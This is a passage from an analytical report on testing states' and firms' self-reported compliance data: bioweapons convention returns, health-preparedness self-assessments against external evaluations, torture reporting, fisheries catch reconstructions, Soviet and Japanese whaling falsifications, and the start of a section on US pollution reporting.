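The sales records came from companies that had no part in Iraq's declarations, and the discrepancy was far too large to be a clerical error. But the inspectors also had legal powers that the Biological Weapons Convention does not give anyone. A member that found a similar discrepancy today could ask for consultations or take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

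### Comparing returns with open sources

Outsiders can try to check returns against published information. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil society groups, did this kind of monitoring. For its *BioWeapons Monitor 2011*, local researchers gathered open-source information on eight states and requested more. *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* covered 19 states, including China, Russia and the United States. Such reports can expose a particular omission, but 19 states are about a tenth of the membership, and researchers can compare their findings only with returns they are allowed to read. An omission rate calculated from public returns would therefore cover only the governments most willing to be checked.

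Laboratories are a natural place to start because their staff publish papers that name the institution. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used such papers to find laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no comprehensive list existed, so its researchers searched a database for English-language papers from 2006 to 2021. This method misses laboratories that publish only in other languages or, more seriously for this purpose, do not publish at all.

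Using such a map to check returns would require care, because governments have to give details on Form A only of laboratories at level 4, the highest. Suppose a search finds ten high-containment laboratories in a country whose return names two, so that the return appears to omit 80 per cent of them. If seven of the ten are at level 3, the government had to name only three and left out one, an omission rate of a third. The other seven may still matter for security, since scientists can do much of the work with dangerous pathogens below level 4, as Shearer and colleagues point out, but they are missing from the return because of the form's limited scope.

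The press has found omissions that a search of scientific papers would probably miss. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts. The United States, which urges other governments to be open, had mentioned neither project in its returns. American officials said both were defensive and therefore legal, but Form A asks specifically about defensive programmes.

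### Confidence or cover

Supporters say the returns explain activities that might otherwise look suspicious, such as a new army laboratory. Delegates also told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a return helped them learn what was happening in their own countries and find gaps in their laws. These benefits are plausible even if the returns never expose a violation. A false return can also be useful, because it commits a government to a written account that a defector or document may later contradict.

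Critics reply that a violator can file a clean return and gain a reputation for openness. The extent of the problem depends on how differently honest and dishonest governments behave. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments have a secret programme, and that 95 per cent of honest governments and 90 per cent of violators file a return that looks clean. The chance that a government with a clean return is a violator is then:

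(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.7%

The percentages are invented, but the result hardly differs from the original 5 per cent because violators can easily lie on the form. A declaration that reports no violations would be better evidence if violators had reason to fear a check.

Years of Soviet returns revealed nothing about the programme, which supports the critics on this point. But there is little sign that the returns reassured anyone who mattered. Britain and the United States had been suspicious long before they heard from Pasechnik, and they believed him. Returns that few officials read probably give violators little cover and other states little confidence.

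Governments can also use the exchange to make accusations. Russia wants a new form covering countries' military biological work abroad and says the lack of one is a serious gap. Several people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the proposal was politically motivated. One was interested in the information but feared it would feed disinformation.

### The negotiations on verification

Talks on a legally binding verification system collapsed in 2001. In 2022 members set up a working group to consider verification again, along with six other subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block the result.

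The group came close to an agreed report in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), written by an observer of the talks, reports that members had agreed about 93.5 per cent of the draft, some of it only in informal meetings. They had settled the whole section on confidence-building measures and almost all the points on what future talks about verification might cover. All of this remains provisional until members accept the complete report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

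The draft would create another working group, open to all members, to discuss verification, but it would not create inspections or a body to check declarations. During the August session, members disagreed over whether any arrangements the group discussed could be legally binding, a question the United States had raised. They also remained divided over trade restrictions and who could pay into a fund for technical assistance, and failure to agree on either could block the entire report.

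An earlier draft would have slightly expanded the support unit's role by letting it compile factual information from the returns. Switzerland welcomed the idea in August 2025 because the unit's existing reports only count submissions. Iran wanted the text to bar the unit from using open sources, which would have prevented it from comparing returns with any outside evidence.

The working group's final session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference, in 2027, would have to approve its recommendations.

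## Self-assessed implementation reports against outside evaluations

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention list their laws in their yearly returns, but nobody checks whether they apply them. Many government reports on epidemic readiness, by contrast, can be compared with outside evaluations. The International Health Regulations, binding on 196 states and in force since 2007, require each state to be able to detect, report and respond to health emergencies that could cross borders. Every government must grade its own abilities each year, and more than 100 have also invited foreign experts to grade them.

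### Two ways of grading a country

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed both the self-assessment and the external evaluation. From 2010 to 2017, governments assessed themselves with a 256-item questionnaire, which produced a percentage score for each of 13 capacities, such as laboratories or food safety. Only 60 governments returned the questionnaire in 2014, according to *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020). Several panels that reviewed the West African Ebola epidemic then concluded that the self-assessments were inaccurate.

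In 2018 WHO introduced a simpler form, the State Party Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR). Governments now choose a level from 1 to 5 for each of 35 indicators. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes the process in Sierra Leone, where officials from the health, animal health, environment and security services meet for two or three days at the end of the year. Small groups discuss the evidence for each score, and the full group agrees on the result. Staff from WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention help, so the self-assessment is not entirely the government's own work.

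The outside assessment, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), began in 2016 and is voluntary. The host government first grades itself with the JEE's scoring guide and sends the results and supporting documents to a team of foreign specialists. The team spends about five days in the country, four in discussion and one visiting sites such as laboratories and ports. WHO's *International Health Regulation (IHR) Joint External Evaluation (JEE) Country Implementation Guide* (2017) says the process "is not an audit or an inspection". The team and the host's experts try to agree on each score, and WHO publishes the final report once the government has approved it.

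Under WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), level 1 means that a capacity is absent, level 3 that it is in place but lacks secure funding, and level 5 that it works, will last, and is strong enough for the country to help other countries. A country must meet every requirement of one level before it can move to the next, and it must support its answers with documents.

### How far the grades differ

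Tsai and Katz made an early comparison in *Measuring Global Health Security*, using the 32 countries that had both self-assessed and outside scores for the same year. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale. Tsai and Turbat found a gap of about the same size using 74 evaluations.

Some of this gap probably came from differences in how the scores were calculated. Suppose a country meets eight of ten requirements for disease surveillance, and one of the two it lacks belongs to level 3. A questionnaire that counts the share of requirements met gives the country 80 per cent. The outside team can't score it above level 2, which is 40 per cent on the same scale, so the two scores differ by 40 points even though every answer was true.

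The change of form in 2018 supports this explanation. Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, compared average scores before and after the change. In 2017 the average was about 75 per cent for self-assessments and 56 per cent for outside evaluations. In 2018, with the new form, the averages were 53.2 and 52.6 per cent. The outside average changed little, so nearly all of the convergence came from lower self-assessments. However, the paper does not give the number of countries, and the two years may not cover the same ones.

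The largest comparison, *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), supports a more cautious conclusion. It used 108 cases, from 93 states, in which a state had completed both assessments in the same calendar year. WHO experts paired indicators that had the same wording or measured the same thing, producing 1,445 pairs of scores. The researchers multiplied each level by 20 to put it on a 100-point scale and subtracted the outside score from the government's own.

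| Period | Self-assessment form | Outside evaluations | Matched indicators | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Old questionnaire | 52 | 11 | 20 |
| 2018–2020 | First SPAR | 31 | 9 | 8 |
| 2022–2023 | Second SPAR | 22 | 28 | 6 |

Governments thus went from rating themselves a full level higher than the outside teams did to rating themselves about a third of a level higher. The remaining three evaluations, which took place during the pandemic, are too few for a useful average. The 8-point gap for 2018–2020 suggests that the near-perfect match Kandel and colleagues found for 2018 did not last.

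Self-assessments and outside evaluations differed most on capacities that have to work under pressure. In 2017 the gap was 30 points for outbreak response but only 9 for ports and airports. Over the whole period to 2023, early-warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control in hospitals all had average gaps above 20 points. Tsai and Turbat found no significant gap for staffing. They suggest this is because every country has some health workers and a training programme, whether or not these are good enough. An official can check whether an emergency plan exists, but judging whether it would work is harder and leaves more room for optimism.

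### Weaknesses of the comparison

By 2022–2023, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no statistically significant difference between self-assessments and outside evaluations, but with only 22 evaluations, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. The nine indicators that kept the same meaning throughout provide better evidence. Seven of them showed a significant gap in the earliest period, and only one did in the latest.

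The two scores are also not independent. The outside team starts from the host's self-evaluation, sees documents the host has chosen, and negotiates the score with the host's experts. The same officials may write the yearly self-assessment, and if their country completes it at the end of the year, they may already have the outside team's scores. Sierra Leone's officials use both scoring systems at the same workshop. Closer agreement could therefore mean either that governments have become more accurate or that they have learned what score outsiders would give.

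Self-assessed scores fell in every capacity between 2016 and 2017, before the form changed. Tsai and Turbat think governments may have become more careful because outsiders were coming to check, though they also mention a better understanding of the standards and a lack of money as possible reasons. The first explanation would mean that the prospect of an evaluation improves reports, but the data can't distinguish between the three.

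The outside score may also be inaccurate. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, acknowledge that no gold standard exists and that results depend on who is on the evaluation team. Governments also use JEE reports to attract donors, so a host may welcome a low score that shows where it needs money.

Countries volunteer for external evaluation, which limits how far the results apply to countries that have not had one. According to WHO's page on the *Joint external evaluation tool*, 116 countries had completed an evaluation by May 2022. Only two of the 108 matched cases came from the Americas. A government that expects an embarrassing result can decline, so the gap may be larger among unevaluated countries.

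Tsai and Turbat found that large gaps were more common in countries with better ratings for civil liberties. They had tested whether closed governments exaggerate more, on the theory that a free press would expose inflated claims. After they adjusted for economic and social development, civil liberties made no significant difference, but more developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap. They attribute this mainly to different readings of the questions. The scale may also contribute. The lowest outside score is level 1, or 20 points, so a poor country that gives itself 40 can't have a gap above 20, while a rich one that gives itself 100 can have a gap of 80.

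### Scores and the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic made it possible to test outside evaluations of countries' readiness against death rates. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compared the outside scores of 91 countries with their death rates, adjusting for differences such as age and access to health care. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, but had recorded more deaths from COVID-19 three months into the pandemic. After six and twelve months, there was no significant relationship between scores and COVID-19 deaths.

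*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 measures of preparedness, including JEE scores where countries had them, across 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. None had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption were more closely associated with fewer infections. The review *Learning from COVID-19* found that countries with higher self-assessment scores generally reported fewer cases, but some countries with high scores had high death rates.

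Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores by pointing out that a country with good surveillance counts more of its cases and deaths, so it looks worse than a country that misses them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* supports this point, finding that a 10 per cent higher score on a separate index, compiled by outside researchers, was associated with a roughly 15 per cent higher share of infections being recorded. Undercounting is a good reason to distrust studies based on official death counts, but it is a weaker reply to Bollyky and colleagues, who used estimates that correct for it.

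Stoto and colleagues also argue that laboratories and emergency plans are necessary but not sufficient, because leaders have to use them well and the public has to cooperate. If so, an accurate score could still fail to predict deaths. This is plausible, but it means the pandemic provides little evidence that the scores are accurate. A fairer test would compare each score with performance on the task it describes, for example by checking whether countries with high laboratory scores expanded testing faster.

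According to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*, SPAR and the JEE help to establish that a capacity exists, while two other WHO tools, simulation exercises and reviews of real emergencies, show whether it functions. The exercises and reviews are voluntary.

### Laws on paper and laws in use

Legislation is a particularly clear example of the difference between whether a measure exists and whether it works. In the current JEE, a country can move from level 1 to level 4 for its legal instruments by reviewing its laws, finding the gaps and writing what is missing. It doesn't have to show that officials have ever used the laws.

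The UN's human rights committees have long experience with this problem, because governments mostly send them narrative reports. The Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, requires its members to criminalize, investigate and punish torture. Each government must report within a year of joining and every four years after that. A committee of ten independent experts reads the report, questions the government's delegation in public in Geneva and publishes its conclusions.

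The experts can check a claim that torture is illegal by reading the statute. They compare its definition of torture with the treaty's and look at the penalties and any time limit on prosecution. To find out whether anyone applies the law, they ask for the numbers of complaints, investigations, prosecutions, convictions and sentences. They also read "shadow reports", in which human rights groups and others give their own account, often based on interviews with detainees and their lawyers.

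If a government reports no convictions for torture, its police may never torture anyone, or its prosecutors may never charge the officers who do. Hundreds of complaints alongside no convictions make the second explanation more likely. But the government supplies the complaint figures too, and prisoners who fear reprisals do not complain. Shadow reports help most where independent groups can work freely, so the committee often has the least outside evidence about the most repressive states.

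The Philippines made torture a specific crime in 2009. A court first convicted someone under that law in 2016, when it found a police officer guilty of torturing a bus driver. For the seven years in between, the government could truthfully report that it had a law against torture, even though nobody had gone to prison under it.

Governments' reports do seem to have improved. The political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons concluded in *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020) that reports to the human rights committees had become more thorough and candid over time. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), which examined the Convention against Torture, they linked the reporting process to less widespread torture. They suggest that reporting gives local campaigners, journalists and legislators information they can use to press for change.

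This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the reports are true. A ministry may write a fuller report because it has learned what the committee wants to read. Governments that keep reporting may also be those that were already trying to reduce torture. Researchers can adjust for such differences but can't rule them out.

The evidence on laws alone is more discouraging. *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* (2015), by the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture significantly reduce it. Criminal statutes set out penalties and may work better than constitutions, but the finding is a reason not to treat a legal text as evidence of what the police do.

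Reviewers like to count laws because adopting one is a public act with a date and a published text, which they can check from Geneva. Applying a law takes money, trained staff and thousands of decisions, few of which leave a public record. A government that doesn't intend to enforce a law can still pass it, just as a government with a secret weapons programme can file a CBM return that omits it. Even a sincere government may lack the staff to enforce what it has passed. The Montreal Protocol's count of countries with HFC licensing systems has the same weakness, as Tuvalu's unlicensed importers showed.

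## Rebuilding fish and whale catches from other records

Many countries' catch statistics leave out village fishers, much as Tuvalu's trade figures left out unlicensed importers. Researchers have tried to estimate the missing catches from surveys, old reports and counts of boats, but they can only partly test the results because nobody recorded most of those catches. Soviet whaling is a rare case in which the true records survived.

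### What the official catch leaves out

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes the only worldwide statistics on fish catches, based on a form it sends each country every year. Pauly and Zeller explain in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported* (2016) that the office that returns the form is often not the one that collected the data. A national statistics office may merge species or drop the distinction between large and small boats. The form encourages this because it arrives with earlier years' figures already filled in under the old categories. Pauly says in Scientific American's *Global Fish Harvests Far Higher Than Official Figures, Study Says* (2016) that FAO makes the returns consistent with one another but has no mandate to correct them.

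FAO's catch database deliberately excludes discards, the unwanted fish that crews throw back, usually dead. It covers only landings, the fish that crews keep. Studies for FAO estimated discards at 27 million tonnes a year in the early 1990s and 7 million in the early 2000s, but FAO did not add either figure to the database.

Other omissions come from neglect. FAO's form allows for recreational catches, but few countries enter them. Governments rarely count subsistence fishing, in which families eat most of what they catch. Only some include artisanal fishing, which is small-scale but commercial. Illegal catches are mostly missing too.

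### How to reconstruct a catch

Daniel Pauly and Dirk Zeller lead the Sea Around Us, a research group that began at the University of British Columbia. They object to leaving a known fishery blank, because people who use the data later read the blank as zero. Their method, called catch reconstruction, has six steps, and they later added a seventh:

1. Take the reported catch for each year since 1950, usually from FAO.
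2. Look for missing fisheries. If an island's statistics contain no reef fish, for instance, officials have probably overlooked the people who catch them.
3. Search for other evidence, such as household surveys, colonial archives, research papers and local experts.
4. Turn each piece of evidence into an "anchor point", an estimate for one year, and scale it up to the whole country by the number of fishers or the area of coastal sea.
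5. Fill in the years between anchor points. For commercial fishing this usually means drawing a straight line. For other fishing, multiply the catch per person by the number of people.
6. Add the estimates to the reported catch.
7. Score the reliability of the data.

Suppose a country reports only what its trawlers land. In 1990 a survey of one district found that village fishers, who mostly feed their own families, caught 0.5 tonnes each. The district may have had unusually good fishing, so the analyst assumes 0.4 tonnes for each of the country's 30,000 village fishers. A second survey, in 2000, suggests 0.3 tonnes for each of 36,000 fishers. Nobody surveyed 1995, so the analyst uses the midpoints, 0.35 tonnes and 33,000 fishers. A study on board the trawlers found that crews discard one tonne for every four they land.

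| Tonnes | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trawler landings | 20,000 | 18,000 | 16,000 |
| Village catch | 12,000 | 11,550 | 10,800 |
| Discards | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| **Reconstructed catch** | **37,000** | **34,050** | **30,800** |

The reconstructed catch for 2000 is nearly twice the reported one. The analyst's judgement affects the trend as well as the level. If the analyst had trusted the first survey and used 0.5 tonnes, the 1990 total would have been 40,000 tonnes and the decline since then would look steeper.

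If this government starts counting village catches in 2001, its reported total will rise by about two thirds, even though nobody has caught more fish. Mozambique similarly reported that its small-scale catches grew by 800 per cent between 2003 and 2004. In The Maritime Executive's *global fisheries catch declining despite statistics*, Zeller explains that a new reporting scheme had begun to include fishers who had been fishing all along. Neither Mozambique nor FAO corrected the figures for earlier years.

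Analysts can sometimes count part of a missing fishery directly. Dalal Al-Abdulrazzak and Pauly used satellite images to count about 1,900 fishing weirs, which are large fixed traps, along the shores of the Persian Gulf. They estimated that the weirs caught roughly six times as much as governments had reported. Anyone can repeat the count, but the estimate also depends on an assumed catch per weir.

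### A larger catch and a steeper decline

Pauly and Zeller's worldwide estimate combines 247 reconstructions with separate data on tuna and other large ocean fish.

| Million tonnes | FAO | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Catch in 1996, the peak year | 86 | 130 |
| Catch in 2010 | 77 | About 110 |
| Average change per year after 1996 | −0.38 | −1.22 |

The reconstruction's figure for 2010 is the sum of its estimates for each type of fishing, some of which are averages for the decade. About 10 million tonnes of the 33-million-tonne gap that year were discards, which FAO does not include in its catch figures. Governments may have failed to count the remaining 23 million or so.

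The difference in trend matters more for policy, because FAO had described the world catch as stable. In the reconstruction, industrial landings fell from 87 million tonnes in 2000 to 73 million in 2010, while artisanal catches slowly grew. Over the same period, governments were adding more small-scale fishing to their reports, which partly hid the industrial decline. Some of the growth in official figures is also hard to believe. FAO called the increases reported by some Asian countries "astonishing", including a rise of 121 per cent in Myanmar over a decade. Indonesia's official catch in the west of the country hardly changed when it banned trawling there in 1980.

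The researchers for each country expressed the uncertainty by scoring their own data from 1 to 4, which stood for margins of error of 50, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. In an email to the journal *Nature*, Pauly complained that this made the range for the world total "absurdly large". He and Zeller had first used another method, which gave a narrow range, but a reviewer objected. Pauly argues that the national estimates are independent, so their errors should cancel out. If 247 estimates of equal size each had an independent error of 30 per cent, the error in the total would be only about 2 per cent (30 ÷ √247). But the national teams used the same method and often the same assumptions, for example that fishing continues steadily between surveys. Errors from a shared assumption would not cancel out, so the reviewer was probably right to want a wider range.

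### The dispute with FAO

FAO's first response, in January 2016, was friendly. It said that reconstruction "has merit", that catch statistics "can and should be improved", and that this would take money and commitment from governments, but it had "technical reservations" about the trends. The argument sharpened in 2017, when Yimin Ye, Manuel Barange and colleagues defended FAO against a later article by Pauly and Zeller. Pauly and Zeller replied with *The best catch data that can possibly be* (2017), which disputed the claim that FAO's statistics were "the best they can possibly be".

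The reconstruction uses interpolation, which makes small-scale catches look smoother than they can have been, as Pauly and Zeller acknowledge, so the slow growth in artisanal fishing is partly a product of the method. This is a good reason to doubt the estimated size of the small-scale catch, but a weaker reason to doubt the overall decline, which comes mainly from industrial fishing, where records are better.

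Including discards also complicates the trend. Crews have been throwing back less fish since the late 1980s, which lowers the reconstructed catch even though less waste is an improvement. However, industrial landings alone fell by 14 million tonnes between 2000 and 2010, so less waste cannot be the main cause of the decline. Landings plus discards are the better measure of how many fish the fleets kill, while landings alone are the better measure of how much seafood reaches people.

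Other fisheries scientists objected to what Pauly and Zeller inferred about the fish that remain. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Do “Catch Reconstructions” really Implicate Overfishing?*, Michel Kaiser of Bangor University argues that catches are a poor gauge of a fishery's health, which scientists assess separately. A catch can fall because fish are scarce or because a government has cut quotas. Pauly and Zeller had tested whether quota cuts explained the decline by excluding the countries that rely most on quotas: the United States, Australia, New Zealand and those of north-western Europe. The rest of the world's catch still fell by 1.01 million tonnes a year. Quota cuts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline, but Kaiser is right that catch data alone cannot show how many fish are left.

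In the 2017 rejoinder, Pauly and Zeller say they do not claim to replace FAO's work. They want FAO to treat its own numbers as estimates that evidence can refute, and to correct past years whenever a country starts counting a new fishery. Otherwise, recent catches look too large beside earlier ones, which they call "presentist bias". Saving Seafood (2018) summarises a later article in which they use this bias to explain why FAO's series looks stable. The argument about presentist bias is their strongest, because it doesn't depend on the exact size of any missing catch.

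The Sea Around Us still maintains the reconstructed data. Zeller, Palomares and Pauly describe a free public database that runs from 1950 to nearly the present and divides the catch by country, species and fishing gear. Other scientists use it in place of FAO's figures. *Global fishing patterns amplify human exposures to methylmercury*, for instance, relies on it for catches from 2001 to 2010. The study shows that the data are useful for detailed maps, but it doesn't test their accuracy because it uses them as an input.

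### China's catches that were too large

Governments can also report fish that nobody caught. In *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* (2001), Watson and Pauly concluded that China had over-reported its catch by enough to distort the world total.

Researchers assigned reported catches to map cells half a degree wide. They used a regression, a statistical formula fitted to the data, to predict the catch in each area from conditions such as depth, ice cover and plankton growth. According to Newsweek (2002), the predictions were accurate in most places but far below the official figures for China. For 1999, the model predicted a catch of about 5.5 million tonnes in Chinese waters, while the government had reported about 10.1 million. If the official figures were right, these waters were nearly as productive as those off Peru, which are among the richest in the world.

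Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions* reports that China accounted for 40 per cent of the worldwide difference between reported and corrected catches. The corrected world catch had been falling since 1988, although official figures showed it rising.

A model can show that a figure is unusual without showing that it is false. *Marine seafood production via intense exploitation and cultivation in China* points out that Watson and Pauly left out fishing effort because they assumed that catches everywhere were close to the maximum sustainable level. Later research found that this was not true of many fisheries. China also has the world's most powerful fishing fleet, which may have increased the supply of smaller fish by removing large predators. Some of the reported catch above the model's prediction could therefore have been real.

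Other evidence does point to exaggeration. Local officials supplied the figures, and their promotion depended partly on exceeding output targets. Pang, Pauly and Watson describe this background in *The Marine Fisheries of China* and note similar over-reporting in other kinds of food production. The central government had announced a policy of zero growth in catches, partly to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Newsweek quotes a man who said he and his colleagues often called local agencies to ask whether their numbers were real. The agencies said they were, "but we have no proof".

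FAO took the problem seriously but played down its scope. When Science News contacted Richard Grainger, who ran FAO's fisheries data unit, for *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, he was in China helping local authorities improve their statistics. He said the "alleged discrepancies" mattered mainly for China's coastal fisheries. His comment understates the effect on the world catch total, which was the subject of Watson and Pauly's article.

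After an agricultural census, China cut its fisheries production figures for 2006 by more than 10 per cent, and FAO lowered its estimates for earlier years. China revised its figures down again after a census in 2016. These corrections support Watson and Pauly's finding that China over-reported its catches, but they are smaller than the cut of almost half that the pair's model implied.

China also seems to have under-reported what its ships caught abroad. In *China's distant‐water fisheries in the 21st century*, Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues combined reported sightings of Chinese vessels with the typical yearly catch of each vessel type. They estimated a catch of about 4.6 million tonnes a year for 2000–2011, when China was reporting less than 0.4 million. The estimate is rough, but officials would have had a reason to report less abroad, even though a large catch at home could help their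 careers. Large catches off West Africa might have led host governments to demand higher fees.

### The Soviet Union's two sets of whaling figures

China's true fish catch is still disputed because nobody has produced a second, accurate set of catch records. Such records do exist for Soviet whaling. A 1946 convention required members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to respect catch limits, spare some species and report the species, sex, length and location of every whale they killed. From 1948 the Soviet Union sent the Commission false figures and kept the true ones in secret reports at home.

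Some of the fleets' biologists preserved their own records at personal risk. Science reports that Dimitri Tormosov took nearly 60,000 pages, each describing one whale, from a ministry laboratory one at a time and hid them in his potato cellar. Yuri Mikhalev gave copies of his data to colleagues elsewhere and lost his research job after complaining about the false figures. The foreword to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* describes how a leading Russian scientist admitted the deception to 1,500 scientists in 1993. Researchers later found many of the industry's own reports in a state archive in Vladivostok.

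*Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham) estimates from these sources that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them, or about one in three. The table gives the paper's figures for the Antarctic.

| Antarctic catch, 1946–1986 | Reported to the IWC | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
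| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| **All species** | **185,768** | **338,336** |

The Soviet Union reported killing about 8,000 more fin whales than its fleets actually killed. The reason is uncertain, but officials may have needed to report extra legal catches to account for the oil and meat the fleets produced.

The secret reports could also contain errors. They went to a ministry that paid bonuses for large catches, so crews had some reason to exaggerate, and a few internal reports do overstate the catch of certain species. But former fleet biologists have confirmed that the reports are generally reliable, and their notes on individual whales provide a second source. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, gives a total of 190,183 whales from records, or 195,783 with an allowance for years when sperm whale data are missing.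 Estimates therefore make up about 3 per cent of the higher figure, whereas nearly all the unreported fish in Pauly and Zeller's reconstruction depend partly on assumptions.

The whalers broke the rules to meet output targets. Crews that met or exceeded the plan earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at the level just achieved. In 1966, 73 per cent of the whales that one North Pacific fleet killed were illegal catches, but the fleet still missed its target. Chinese officials could meet a target by reporting fish that were never caught, but whaling fleets had to deliver oil and meat, so they killed whales illegally and the government hid those catches from the IWC.

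The false reports also misled the IWC about which whales needed protection. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported many of them as larger males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which were already badly depleted. In the Southern Hemisphere, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand soon closed because they could not find enough whales.

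### Why observers came only in 1972

Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but the scheme took effect only in 1972. A secret Soviet report from the early 1960s helps explain the delay. It said that Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 60 per cent of their whales in violation of the rules and that observers would end those catches.

The Soviet Union delayed the observer scheme but rarely opposed it outright. When Norway and the Netherlands temporarily left the convention in a dispute over quotas, Soviet delegates said a scheme would be useless until every whaling country was bound by it. They then wanted to wait until governments had ratified a new quota agreement, and later to renegotiate the quotas. At one point they would accept observers only from communist countries. Japan often helped to delay the scheme, and the IWC's slow procedure for changing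 its rules added several years.

Other governments had grounds for suspicion. Soviet fleets hunted out of season, and the IWC's scientific advisers found the Soviet data so odd that they ignored most of it. Scientists had fired tags into humpbacks to track them, and Soviet whalers returned two of the tags but reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. At meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials openly discussed Soviet cheating. But Norway would not raise the matter at the IWC because it feared that the Soviet Union would leave. The convention also had a procedure for countries to report their own violations but not each other's. Few people seem to have guessed how large the illegal catch was.

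The observers ended the largest violations but not all of them. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and kept quiet. Others were easy to avoid, since one person could not watch the deck all day. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews killed at least 17 protected blue whales in the scheme's first year. They had to distract the observer for only about half an hour while they cut up a whale.

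### Testing Japan's reports with Soviet records

Once the true Soviet catches were known, researchers could use them to check Japan's reports. For the North Pacific, *What's the catch* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compared the lengths of female sperm whales in the secret Soviet reports with the lengths Japan had reported to the IWC.

| Female sperm whales | Killed | At least 11.6 metres long |
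|---|---|---|
| Soviet fleets, 1968–1969 (true records) | 12,578 | 6.6% |
| Japanese fleets, 1968–1969 (as reported) | 1,568 | 97.3% |
| Soviet fleets, 1973–1974 | 4,366 | 2.7% |
| Japanese fleets, 1973–1974 (as reported) | 821 | 11.7% |

Different hunting grounds cannot explain the contrast between the Japanese and Soviet figures. Two Japanese fleets reported that almost all of the 461 females they killed in one area in August 1969 were of legal length. A Soviet fleet working there in the same month killed 250 females, of which only eight were of legal length. Soviet crews also wanted the largest whales they could find, because those yielded the most oil.

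The share of long females in Japan's reports fell sharply after 1972. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the drop to the observers, but the IWC also lowered the minimum length at about the same time, which gave Japanese whalers less reason to overstate a whale's length. Either explanation implies that the earlier figures were false.

Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, found the same pattern in the Southern Hemisphere. Japan reported 98.5 per cent of females as being of legal length, and nearly nine in ten of all reported lengths fell between 11.6 and 12 metres, just above the legal minimum. These comparisons are strong evidence that Japan's fleets falsified lengths, but they do not show the true lengths. By 2015 no private records from the Japanese factory ships had been found.

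## Testing the pollution figures that firms report

A chemical plant's pollution report can be badly wrong even if everyone who worked on it was honest, because the plant seldom has a direct way to measure what escapes through its valves and vents. By contrast, a whaler can measure a whale with a tape, so a false length is usually a lie. Governments build many of their treaty reports from figures like the plant's. Firms' reports are easier to test than governments' reports, because a national register covers thousands of plants that researchers can compare. In India, researchers and a regulator ran an experiment on firms' reports.

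### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known pollution register is the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *Basics of TRI Reporting*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a plant files a form each year for every listed chemical it handles in large enough quantities. The plant reports how much it released into air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant.

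A plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical, and has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, which EPA defines as 20,000 working hours a year. The list has about 800 substances, according to *Who Must Submit TRI Reports Due July 1*, a guide by the training company Lion. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year (11.3 tonnes) for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) for using it in other ways, such as cleaning. Mercury and some other especially harmful substances have much lower thresholds.

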